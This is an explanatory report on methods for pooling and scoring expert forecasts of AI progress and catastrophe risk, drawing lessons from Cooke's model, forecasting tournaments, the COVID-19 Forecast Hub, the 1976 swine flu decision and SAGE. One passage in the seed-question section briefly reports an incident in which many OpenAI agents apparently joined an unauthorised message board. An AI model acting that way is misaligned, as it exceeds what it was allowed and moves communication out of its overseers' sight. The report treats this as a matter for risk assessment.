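When experts hold similar views, the choice hardly matters. Estimates of 4% and 6% give 5.0% under the first rule and 4.9% under the second. When they split into two distant groups, no expert holds a view near the middle, so the rule has to invent one. The relative size of the groups then matters as well:

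| Share of experts in the concerned group | Median | Average of probabilities | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1% | 2.6% | 0.2% |
| 50% | 12.6% | 12.6% | 1.8% |
| 90% | 25% | 22.5% | 15.7% |

The median is 0.1% with 51 sceptics and 49 concerned experts, but it jumps to 25% if two sceptics change sides. Whoever chooses the experts can therefore decide the result.

Each rule suits a different kind of disagreement. Averaging probabilities makes sense if one camp is right about how the world works and the other is wrong, and nobody can tell which. If each has an even chance of being right, the chance of catastrophe is the average of their estimates. The geometric mean of odds makes more sense if the experts have read similar evidence with different errors, because it averages how strongly each person thinks the evidence points one way. Unlike averaging probabilities, it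 also gives the same answer whether the experts update on new evidence before or after someone pools their views, provided they agree on the strength of that evidence.

But a single very small estimate can pull the geometric mean down sharply. If the sceptics said one in a million instead of one in a thousand, the pooled figure would fall from 1.8% to 0.06%, and a single answer of zero would make it zero. The arithmetic mean has the opposite weakness, because the sceptics' number hardly affects it.

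The AI camps disagree about causes and how technology develops, so averaging fits them somewhat better. Giving each camp equal weight is still a judgement that no formula can supply. An adviser would serve a minister better by reporting both numbers, the size of each camp, and the reasons for the split.

Pooling dates takes still more judgement. Grace and colleagues asked each respondent for three year-probability pairs, fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers, and averaged the curves. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that both the fitting and the averaging involve choices that a reader of the final date does not see.

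### Experts who share their sources

A large group is more accurate than one person only if the members' errors partly cancel out. Suppose that n experts are equally accurate and that the correlation between any two experts' errors is ρ, where 0 means that the errors are unrelated and 1 that everyone makes the same one. The variance of their average is then (1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n times the variance of a single expert's estimate. The group is therefore worth this many independent experts:

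n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If the errors of 100 experts have a correlation of 0.3, the group is equivalent to 100/(1 + 99 × 0.3), or about three, independent experts. A thousand such experts would still be equivalent to about three, since the result can never exceed 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation. Nobody knows the correlation for AI researchers, because forecasts of catastrophe have no outcomes from which to measure errors. The 400 scientists who signed the October 2026 open letter would be equivalent to about three independent judges if the correlation were 0.3, and about 19 if it were 0.05.

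A survey's margin of error measures how well it captured average opinion among researchers, who could all be wrong in the same direction even when the margin is narrow. Grace and colleagues had a smaller margin in 2023 than in 2022 because they had more respondents, and they warn that the respondents' views had not moved closer together.

Organisers can increase the correlation between respondents' answers through whom they invite and what they ask them to read. One commenter on *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines*, a February 2026 poll, complained that the organisers had invited people partly because they shared an outlook, told them to read memos by prominent members of the same circle, and then presented their agreement as a finding. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked 241 language models from 33 developers the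 AI Impacts question. Those models learned from much of the same text, which probably included reports of the AI Impacts survey, so their answers add very little independent evidence.

### The Delphi method

In the 1950s and 1960s, Norman Dalkey, Olaf Helmer and others at the RAND Corporation developed the Delphi method to gather expert opinion without letting senior or talkative people dominate. An organiser sends the experts the same questions, and they answer anonymously. The organiser returns a summary, usually the median and the spread, along with the reasons people gave for unusual answers. The experts may then revise their estimates, and the process repeats until the answers settle, often after two to four rounds. The organiser reports the final median and, ideally, the remaining disagreement.

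Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed experiments on the Delphi method in 1999. Delphi groups were more accurate than a simple pool of individual estimates in 12 studies, less accurate in two and equally accurate in two. They also usually did better than groups that met and talked.

Most of those experiments used questions with checkable answers. When a question has no checkable answer, participants may move towards the median because they have heard new reasons or because they are uncomfortable being outliers, and an official who sees only the final figure cannot tell which. Delphi also gives every participant equal weight, regardless of past accuracy.

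### Cooke's classical model

Roger Cooke, a mathematician then at Delft University of Technology, proposed weighting experts by their accuracy. His "classical model", set out in a 1991 book, is the best-known form of structured expert judgement, in which experts' estimates are elicited by a fixed protocol.

Each expert answers the questions of interest and also ten or more seed questions, whose answers the analyst knows or will soon know but the experts do not. For each quantity, the expert gives a low number that the true value has a 5% chance of falling below, a median, and a high number that it has a 95% chance of falling below. Over many questions, about 5% of true values should fall below the expert's low number, 45% between the low number and the median, 45% between the median and the high number, and 5% above the high number.

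The calibration score measures how well an expert's answers match those percentages. It is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least as badly by chance. On 20 seed questions, an expert whose ranges miss the truth four times, twice on each side, scores about 0.62 if the other true values split evenly above and below the expert's medians. An expert whose ranges miss ten times, five on each side, scores about 0.00014 with the same even split.

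An expert could achieve good calibration by giving uselessly wide ranges, so Cooke added an information score, which rewards narrow ones. An expert's weight is the calibration score multiplied by the information score, and experts whose calibration falls below a cut-off get no weight. Information scores usually differ much less than calibration scores, so an expert cannot make up for frequent mistakes by giving narrow ranges. The analyst then averages the experts' probability distributions using these weights.

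Performance weights might merely reward luck on the seed questions. Abigail Colson and Cooke tested this in 2017 on 33 studies carried out since 2006. They set the weights using 80% of each study's seed questions, predicted the rest, and repeated this for every such split. On a combined measure of calibration and information, performance weights did better than equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies. If the two methods were equally good, a result that lopsided would occur about once in a thousand times. But the advantage came from narrower ranges, and on calibration alone, performance weights did somewhat worse on the held-out questions. A policymaker who most fears an outcome outside the predicted range might therefore prefer equal weights.

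### Asking ice-sheet experts for numbers

Jonathan Bamber and four colleagues, including Cooke and Michael Oppenheimer, applied Cooke's method to the rapid ice loss that the IPCC had left out of its 2007 range.

In 2018, 22 ice-sheet specialists attended two-day workshops in the United States and Britain. They answered 16 seed questions and then estimated how much Greenland, West Antarctica and East Antarctica would each add to sea level under two levels of warming. They made separate estimates for snowfall, melting and the flow of ice into the sea, and judged whether these were likely to change together. Those judgments affect the worst-case estimate because bad outcomes with a common cause are much more likely to coincide than independent ones.

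In the results, published in 2019, the ice sheets' median contribution to sea-level rise by 2100 was 26 centimetres for warming of 2°C, with a 5% chance of more than 81 centimetres. For 5°C, the median was 51 centimetres, with a 5% chance of more than 178. Once the team added the expansion of warmer water and the melting of other glaciers, the total rise for 5°C had about a 5% chance of exceeding two metres.

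In its 2021 report, the IPCC used these estimates, together with a model of collapsing ice cliffs, only for a separate low-confidence projection. This raised the upper end of projected sea-level rise by 2100 under very high emissions from 1.01 to 1.60 metres. Nobody can check the numbers until much later this century.

### What seed questions would serve for AI

Seed questions should draw on the same knowledge as the question the analyst wants answered. For ice sheets, an analyst can ask about recent measurements that the experts have not seen. For AI, the nearest equivalents are quantities that people will know within months. In spring 2026, for example, LEAP's experts predicted how long a software task AI could complete with 80% success by the end of the year, measured by the time a person needs to do it. Their median forecast was 3.4 hours, and a model had already reached 3.1 hours before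 the survey closed in May.

Longer-term questions sometimes resolve early. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that, among the experts LEAP asked in 2025, a quarter gave AI at least an 81% chance of solving or substantially helping to solve a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics by 2040, while another quarter gave it 30% or less. OpenAI's agents solved one, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026. One event is not enough to show which experts forecast more accurately, since things with a 30% chance do happen, but a dozen such questions would start to.

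The choice of seeds could change the ranking. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares dated forecasts with events. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* summarizes the result: the pooled forecast was about right on benchmark scores, too low on AI companies' revenue and too high on public attention to AI. An analyst would give these forecasters a high weight if the only seeds were benchmarks, but a low weight if the only seed was revenue.

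A good general forecasting record does not ensure accurate forecasts about AI. Superforecasters earned their reputation largely by forecasting geopolitics, and Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that they underestimated recent AI progress more than AI experts did.

LEAP's organisers plan to identify the most accurate panellists and see what else they believe, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. That would be close to Cooke's method, and it could work well for capability claims about the next few years. It would help less with claims about loss of control, because someone can predict benchmark scores accurately without knowing how systems behave when they could escape oversight. Unpublished safety tests might provide better seed questions. For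 instance, before METR's findings on the Hugging Face incident became public, an analyst with access to them could have asked experts how many of OpenAI's 10,000 agents would join an unauthorised message board.

### Narayanan and Kapoor's objection

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who regard AI as a "normal technology", think governments should ignore pooled probabilities of extinction. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they argue that a government must be able to justify any estimate it uses to restrict people's freedom. In their view, estimates of extinction by AI rest on personal judgement, which they call "feelings dressed up as numbers". Insurers can use records of past accidents, but no past event is similar enough to extinction by AI. Astronomers can estimate the danger from large asteroids by combining physics with records of small impacts,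 but no comparable theory predicts how AI and its governance will develop.

They support this with results from a 2022 forecasting tournament whose participants spent months trying to persuade each other. Few changed their minds, and the middle half of the AI experts' estimates of the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 still ranged from 0.25% to 12%.

They argue that track records cannot validate these estimates. Suppose one forecaster knows the true probability of every event, while a second also knows it but never gives a forecast below 1%. The second overstates a one-in-a-million danger by a factor of 10,000. Yet because such events almost never happen, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the first is better under one common scoring rule, and around a trillion under another. They add that people who think AI will change the world are more likely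 to become AI researchers, and that people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting it; pooling does not remove a bias that most of the experts share.

One reader replied below the essay that uncertainty also weakens the case against restrictions. If nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor cannot be confident that restricting AI development is unnecessary, or that it would probably increase the danger, as they also claim. They want policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and the reader asked why policies should not also have to help if the risk is high. Their answer is that the burden of proof lies with whoever wants to limit freedom. That is a respectable political principle for deciding who must produce evidence, but it doesn't reduce the uncertainty about the size of the danger.

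Grace and colleagues defend AI researchers' guesses more modestly, as one useful piece of evidence among several. They concede that the researchers are not forecasting experts and that framing effects cast doubt on the answers.

LEAP's organisers have tried to make the guesses more useful by tying them to assumptions about capabilities. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert in mid-2026 gave a 2% chance of an AI-related catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 if AI progress is slow until 2030, and 10% if it is rapid. These probabilities are as hard to justify as any others. But a legislator can infer from the fivefold ratio that these experts consider early evidence about the pace of progress highly relevant to the danger.

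Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is persuasive about estimates of extinction risk, which nobody can score. It applies much less to capability claims, as they acknowledge. They accept forecasts of AI milestones and economic effects if the outcome is clearly defined, and Narayanan co-authored LEAP's founding paper.

### Lohn's alternative to a single probability

Andrew Lohn, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, thinks experts should state how much they do not know. In his example, someone has seen three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. A guess based on those three sides puts the probability of rolling a star at 1/3. But only one of the six sides is known to have a star, so the "Belief" in a star is 1/6. Up to four sides could have one, so the "Plausibility" of a star is 4/6. The gap between the two represents ignorance.

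For AI, Lohn would have each expert divide 100% between certainty that a catastrophe will happen, certainty that it will not, and ignorance. Belief is the first share, and Plausibility is everything except certainty that it will not happen. He calculates an ordinary probability by leaving ignorance out and dividing certainty for by the total of certainty for and against. The same probability can then express very different opinions:

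| Possible view | Certain it will happen | Certain it will not | Ignorance | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned, with firm knowledge | 25% | 75% | 0% | 25% |
| Concerned, with almost no knowledge | 0.05% | 0.15% | 99.8% | 25% |
| Sceptical, with moderate knowledge | 0.05% | 49.95% | 50% | 0.1% |

The last two people agree completely about the evidence for a catastrophe, but their probabilities (25% and 0.1%) differ 250-fold because the sceptic sees much stronger evidence against it. A committee that heard only the probabilities would question them about the evidence for a catastrophe instead of the evidence against it.

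The result of pooling these statements again depends on the assumptions and the formula. Lohn takes two independent experts who are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe. If the remainder represents ignorance, their combined Belief rises to 32%, because both have some reason to expect a catastrophe and neither has any reason against it. If the remainder represents certainty of a safe outcome, the combined Belief is 3% or 4.2%, depending on the formula. Lohn acknowledges that this variety of results is an important shortcoming, and that the new numbers may be no more accurate than probabilities.

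His practical advice, which does not depend on the formulas, is that policymakers keep asking for a probability but also ask how strong the evidence is that the event will happen and how strong the evidence is that it will not. A senator could ask both questions in a five-minute slot, and the committee would learn more from the answers than from a more precise probability.

### Use by governments

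No legislature or regulator appears to have based an AI law or rule on a pooled probability, but officials have used expert numbers more loosely. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because she put the chance of an AI catastrophe at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor cite her remark as a sign that people attach very different meanings to the same figure.

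Governments have been more willing to use structured elicitation in fields other than AI. In the 1990s the European Commission and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission jointly elicited experts' estimates of the consequences of reactor accidents, and scientists advising the authorities on Montserrat used Cooke's weights to assess the island's erupting volcano. Those experts could draw on measurements and earlier events, and officials had to make decisions that depended directly on the estimates, such as where people could safely live.

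In AI, the European Union has come closest. Companies that sign the safety chapter of its 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI must estimate when they will develop models that reach a higher tier of risk. They may give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and may take pooled forecasts and surveys into account. They must explain their assumptions, but they choose which forecasts to use, and a later date may mean fewer difficult questions from the regulator.

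## Forecasts scored against what happened

A regulator who receives a developer's forecast under the European code would want to know how often that forecaster has been right before. To find out, the regulator needs a written record of predictions that an outsider can score, and few AI researchers have one. Weather services have kept such records for decades, and organisers of forecasting tournaments have borrowed their methods.

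### The Brier score

Nobody can score "AI will soon rival mathematicians", because it has no date and no rule for deciding whether it came true. "An AI system will reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025" has both, as long as the organisers settle details such as whether the system must keep to the students' time limit. A forecaster answers with a probability, p. After the date passes, the organisers set the outcome, o, at 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The usual measure of the error is the Brier score, which the American meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. For a yes-or-no question it is

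Brier score = (p − o)²

Zero is a perfect score and 1 is the worst possible. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

AI systems did reach the gold-medal standard in July 2025. A confident sceptic who had said 2% and a confident enthusiast who had said 90% would have scored:

Sceptic: (0.02 − 1)² = 0.960

Enthusiast: (0.90 − 1)² = 0.010

The enthusiast wins easily, but one question proves little. Elon Musk predicted that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and it was not. If the pair had given the same two probabilities for that claim, the enthusiast would have scored 0.81 and the sceptic 0.0004. Their averages over both questions would be 0.41 and 0.48, both worse than the 0.25 average of someone who answered 50% each time.

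The Brier score also rewards honesty, whereas hearings have no penalty for exaggeration. A witness who believes an event has a 30% chance but says 90% to alarm a committee has an expected score of 0.3 × 0.1² + 0.7 × 0.9², or 0.57. Saying 30% gives an expected score of 0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3², or 0.21, which is the lowest possible.

With enough questions, a scorer can also check calibration, which is whether events a forecaster rates at 30% happen about 30% of the time. Crowds are often well calibrated. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* described an analysis of about one million resolved questions and contracts on four forecasting platforms. The forecasts generally matched how often events occurred, but showed systematic bias in some highly consequential areas.

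### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament from June to October 2022, and Narayanan and Kapoor cite the spread of its extinction estimates. The 169 participants were superforecasters and experts on threats such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. They first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. In the third stage the organisers mixed the two groups, and in the fourth each team read another team's summary of its arguments. Participants could revise their forecasts along the way.

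The organisers could pay for accuracy on questions that would be settled soon, but not on questions about 2050 or 2100. For the distant questions they used "reciprocal scoring", which rewarded participants for predicting what the other experts and superforecasters would say. They also gave prizes for persuasive written arguments.

Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the Institute, gives these median forecasts from 88 superforecasters and about 30 AI experts:

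| Event caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10% of people die within five years | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Fewer than 5,000 people survive | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The experts' probability of extinction by 2100 was about eight times the superforecasters', and four months of argument barely changed the gap. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suspect that people looked for evidence to confirm what they already thought, since no outcome could prove them wrong for decades. The participants most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, and they overestimated how worried everyone else was.

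The format may also have been at fault. In the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, former participants described slow written exchanges with a dozen mostly anonymous teammates. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. But more time might not have helped. In an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger said that participants in the Institute's later adversarial collaboration on AI risk, a joint study by people who disagreed, spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the subject and still converged very little.

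About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Concern about AI is common in that movement, so a different set of AI experts might have started with forecasts closer to those of the superforecasters.

Participants who did best at reciprocal scoring gave lower estimates of the danger. Among AI experts, the top fifth put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 0.24%, though that group had only five people. The superforecasters' advantage came from predicting one another's answers, which may show only that they are a small group who often talk to each other.

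Despite the eightfold gap between their probabilities, both groups gave AI the largest share when the organisers asked them to divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the threats. A minister with a modest research budget could follow that advice without deciding whose probability was right.

### The first 38 answers

By 2025 the Institute could score 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Both groups had underestimated AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group had assigned to the progress that occurred:

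| AI milestone | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

For the Olympiad, these probabilities give Brier scores of 0.95 for the superforecasters and 0.84 for the experts, so the experts did better but both groups did badly. The median superforecaster had expected the gold medal in 2035 and the median expert in 2030.

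The four milestones give officials only limited reason to trust experts over superforecasters on AI, because faster general progress in language models would raise all four at once. The experts were also more optimistic about green technology, and there their optimism made their forecasts less accurate. They forecast that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters forecast $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Over all the questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

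Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other extending the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but it still did not beat the trend line. A committee without access to superforecasters could reasonably plot the last few years' results and extend the line.

The correlations between participants' short-term accuracy and their estimates of long-term risks were all close to zero. The organisers had hoped that accuracy would show whose long-term views deserved more trust, but it did not.

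### A continuing panel

LEAP, the Institute's monthly panel, should build a record faster than the tournament did. Murphy and colleagues recruited 339 experts. In the second wave, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public also answered the questions.

In the ninth wave, which closed in June 2026, the median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median superforecaster said 70% and the public 35%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. Superforecasters also expected artificial general intelligence in 2047, slightly earlier than the experts' 2050. Superforecasters were less alarmed than experts in the 2022 tournament, so those forecasts may not reflect what they think now, although a disaster that kills 50 people is very different from extinction.

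One LEAP question shows how a forecast's score can depend on the rules for resolving it. The median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government ordered a halt to foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The order did not count because Anthropic had already released both models, but a politician could still cite it as proof that the forecasters had been too cautious.

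Todd, who sits on the panel, has compared some of its forecasts with what happened. In 2025 he predicted that the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming problems, would reach 23% by the end of 2026. His forecast was well above every group's average, but AI reached 53% a year early. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, he predicted 32% by the end of 2026, which was again more optimistic than most, but the best score was 94% by September. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of the year, but the companies passed $100 billion in July.

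Most panellists correctly expected no large effect on economic output or employment by now. Todd picked the questions himself, so this is not a full scoring of LEAP. Still, the pattern fits the 2022 tournament, in which forecasters also mostly underestimated how quickly AI would master tests.

### Named researchers

The prominent figures in the dispute seldom attach probabilities to their predictions, so anyone who grades them has to interpret what they said. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks 11 well-known predictions. By September, five had come due and only one, a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad, had come true. The four misses were all by people who expected too much too soon:

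- Hinton on AI replacing radiologists
- Amodei on AI writing 90% of code by 2025
- Musk on AI surpassing any human by the end of 2025
- Sam Altman on AI agents joining the workforce in 2025

One success in five is less damning than it looks because the site selects the boldest predictions, which fail more often than modest ones. The site also has to treat hedged statements as firm. Altman wrote that the first agents "may" join the workforce in 2025. Counted as a miss, that forecast has a Brier score of 0.16 if he meant a 40% chance and 1 if he meant certainty. Hinton said in 2016 that AI would outperform radiologists within five years, then added that it might take ten.

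Sceptics have also made wrong forecasts. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, forecast AI's progress on major open problems in mathematics, which few others foresaw. Todd recalls that Gary Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy". Fourteen months later OpenAI published its agents' computer-checked proof on the Navier–Stokes problem. LeCun said on Lex Fridman's podcast in January 2022 that a model trained only on text would never learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. GPT-4 could answer a question about this the following year. LeCun might reply that a correct answer does not prove understanding, but then he should name a different test of his claim in advance.

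Less famous researchers were no better at forecasting AI's progress in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median respondent expected AI to take until about 2054 to solve a problem of that kind.

Two people who have advised senators have more useful records. Daniel Kokotajlo co-wrote *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of very rapid progress. The AI Futures Project, which he leads, assessed its own work and estimated that events have moved 70% to 90% as fast as the scenario. The scenario underestimated revenue. It projected annualised revenue of $38 billion for its largest AI company in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion. Ajeya Cotra, one of the planned speakers at Sanders's briefing, came third among the 421 forecasters whose predictions for 2025 Epoch AI helped to score.

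Cotra's result is good evidence that she understands the near-term direction of AI, but it does not vindicate everyone who shares her concerns. In the same contest, people who expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later. The group leaned towards alarm, with three-quarters giving more than a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome. They predicted revenue of $16 billion, when the actual figure was $30.4 billion, and gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of the risk from biological and similar weapons to "high" that year, which it did. But they slightly overestimated AI performance on a leading programming test.

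A bet between Marcus and Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, is easier to score than most public arguments. If AI can do at least eight of the ten tasks they listed in December 2024 by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to charity; otherwise Brundage gives $20,000. Those stakes make sense for Brundage only if he thinks his chance of winning is above about 91% (20,000/22,000). A committee could ask opposing witnesses to agree on a similar list before they testify.

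### The COVID-19 Forecast Hub

American health officials built a far larger record during the pandemic. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and a laboratory at the University of Massachusetts Amherst launched the COVID-19 Forecast Hub in April 2020. By May 2022 it had collected more than 92 million predictions from 110 models, according to *The United States COVID-19 Forecast Hub dataset*. Teams could use any data or method. Youyang Gu, a data scientist with no background in epidemiology, submitted one of the best-known early models.

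Every team had to use the same format, however. For each place and week, it gave a range of numbers with probabilities attached, instead of a single best guess. For much of the pandemic, the organisers combined these forecasts into an ensemble by taking the median at each probability level. If three models' middle estimates of next week's deaths were 900, 1,000 and 2,000, the ensemble's was 1,000. This limits the effect of a bad model, but it also removes an outlier's correct early warning from the combined forecast. The individual forecasts stayed public, so officials could still see the outliers.

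Cramer, Ray and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality*, found that the ensemble gave the most consistently accurate forecasts of deaths from April 2020 to October 2021. About two-thirds of the 27 individual models beat a naive baseline that projected recent numbers forward. Colonna, Nane and colleagues (2022), in *A retrospective assessment of COVID-19 model performance in the USA*, found that most of 22 models did worse than a naive baseline at forecasting deaths in 2021, and that many gave narrow ranges that missed the actual number of deaths. The CDC's ensemble still did well. An ensemble with Cooke's performance weights was better calibrated, while the CDC's had narrower ranges.

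Forecasts of cases were much worse, especially during surges, when officials most needed them. *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* examined ranges that should have contained the true number 95% of the time. As cases climbed in the winter of 2020 and in the Delta and Omicron waves, the ranges contained it less than half the time. Deaths are easier to predict because they follow infections by weeks, so a forecaster can already see much of what is coming.

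The CDC published the forecasts weekly on its website and used the ensemble in its public communications. It later stopped posting case forecasts there because they had proved unreliable. Hospitals could use the death and admission forecasts to plan staff and supplies, though it is hard to show that any particular hospital or governor acted differently because of them.

An AI version of the Hub could use the same common format and public archive, but its forecasters would learn more slowly. Fifty states produce about 2,600 weekly results a year, while the Persuasion Tournament produced 38 answers in its first three years. COVID-19 also came in waves, so modellers who missed one turning point soon faced another.

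### Forecasting what has never happened

Track records can show who forecasts better only on questions where the forecasters disagree. In the Persuasion Tournament, the participants most and least worried about AI agreed surprisingly closely on 45 shorter-run indicators. Events before 2030 may therefore give both groups similar scores, even though their forecasts for 2100 remain far apart.

Scoring the long-term forecasts themselves would hardly help. If humanity survives AI until 2100, the experts' 3% will get a Brier score of 0.0009 and the superforecasters' 0.38% a score of 0.00001, both nearly perfect. If humanity does not survive, nobody will be left to score the forecasts. The estimates may also depend heavily on how the question is asked. When the organisers asked members of the public for odds, such as one in a million, instead of percentages, the estimates of extinction risk fell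 by six orders of magnitude. The Institute has not shown whether experts' estimates would change much less.

Capability claims about the next few years are easier to score, but the most important ones concern a break in the trend. Hinton, for example, fears that AI systems will soon speed up their own development. A trend line beats most individual forecasters while conditions are steady, but the Hub's case models failed when conditions changed. A good forecasting record from 2023 to 2026 is therefore weaker evidence about recursive self-improvement than about next year's benchmark scores. The tournament will provide one check in 2030, when its organisers determine whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom has affirmed that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

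Legislators also need conditional forecasts, such as how likely a disaster would be with and without a licensing law. Only one of those futures will happen, so at most half of each forecast can be tested. LEAP's experts expect Americans to report $46 billion of losses from cybercrime in 2031 if AI progresses slowly and $70 billion if it progresses rapidly. The FBI's figure for 2031 will not show what losses would have been had AI progressed at a different pace.

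Forecasts are becoming cheap. A team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks, but *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that AI systems now match the best human forecasters on ordinary questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) found that ten professionals beat a team of the ten best AI forecasters by a margin too small to distinguish from chance. Alexander lists conditional questions among the remaining challenges.

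Easily obtained forecasts may not change many decisions. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that there is less evidence so far that subjective forecasts are useful than there is for weather or economic forecasts. He thinks officials find it hard to rely on a "black box number" from strangers and easier to rely on analysts who can explain what drives a risk. The tournament's organisers collected explanations, but the full report was 754 pages long.

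## Emergency science advice: pandemics and the AI alarm of 2026

Forecasters need years to build a track record, but a government facing an outbreak may have only days to act. It usually consults a few scientists and then decides. Detailed investigations of the American response to swine flu in 1976 and the British response to COVID-19 make it possible to trace what happened to scientists' doubts as their advice passed to politicians.

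### Swine flu, 1976

In February 1976 a soldier at Fort Dix, New Jersey, died of influenza. Laboratories found a swine-type virus in him and several other recruits, and scientists believed a similar virus had caused the 1918 pandemic. Blood tests later suggested that about 230 soldiers had caught it, but nobody found it spreading outside the base. In March President Gerald Ford announced a plan to vaccinate every American, and Congress provided $135 million for it.

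Richard Neustadt, a political scientist, and Harvey Fineberg, a physician, reconstructed the decision in *The Swine Flu Affair* (1978), a study for the next administration's health secretary. The government's outside advisers on vaccines met on 10 March and agreed that a pandemic was possible. Nobody asked them how likely it was, but Neustadt and Fineberg later found that their private estimates had ranged from about 2% to 20%. David Sencer, the head of the CDC, wrote to his superiors of a "strong possibility" of widespread swine flu. The health secretary, David Mathews, then told the White House budget office that, according to projections, the virus would kill a million Americans that year. The warning became more certain each time officials passed it up, although they had no new evidence about the virus.

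On 24 March Ford met a group of experts that included Jonas Salk and Albert Sabin, the rival developers of the polio vaccines. He asked those in favour of the plan to raise their hands, and they all did. He asked for objections and heard none, then offered to see anyone with doubts alone in the Oval Office, but nobody came. Ford had made a real effort to find dissent, but the scientists were looking at a finished plan and some thought he had already decided, so the meeting mostly tested whether they would contradict a president in public.

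The plan also combined two decisions that Ford could have made separately: whether to produce the vaccine and whether to give it to people. Manufacturers had to start in the spring to have vaccine by autumn, but nobody had to be injected until later. Russell Alexander, one of the vaccine advisers, had raised the idea of stockpiling the vaccine until the virus reappeared. Others made the serious argument that influenza could cross the country faster than health workers could vaccinate people. But the government set no date to reconsider the question and did not say what evidence would change its mind. The summer passed without an outbreak, and Sabin came to favour stockpiling, but the programme went ahead.

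Vaccination began on 1 October. The pandemic never came, and officials suspended vaccination on 16 December after reports of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a form of paralysis. More than 40 million people had received the vaccine by then, and the syndrome turned out to affect roughly one extra person for every 100,000 vaccinated.

That does not show that the experts were wrong. If the chance was 10%, no pandemic would come nine times out of ten. A 10% chance of a million deaths easily justifies buying $135 million worth of vaccine, but it is a weaker reason to inject everybody before the virus has reappeared. Ford could not weigh this difference because he never saw the numbers. Neustadt and the historian Ernest May later turned Alexander's point into a general rule that decision-makers should ask what new facts, by what date, would change the plan.

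### How SAGE reaches a single view

The British government gets its emergency advice from the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE), whose membership depends on the emergency. During the pandemic, Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser, chaired it with Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer.

Officials sent SAGE questions, and specialist subgroups did much of the work of answering them. In the modelling subgroup, several university teams separately estimated the same quantities, such as R, the average number of people each infected person infects. The subgroup compared the estimates and agreed on a combined range and a consensus statement. SAGE then discussed the subgroups' papers, and the chairs drew out a common position. The minutes recorded the conclusions, sometimes with a level of confidence, but not who had argued for what. Vallance and Whitty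 then explained the position to ministers. SAGE did not weigh the economic costs; that was the Treasury's job.

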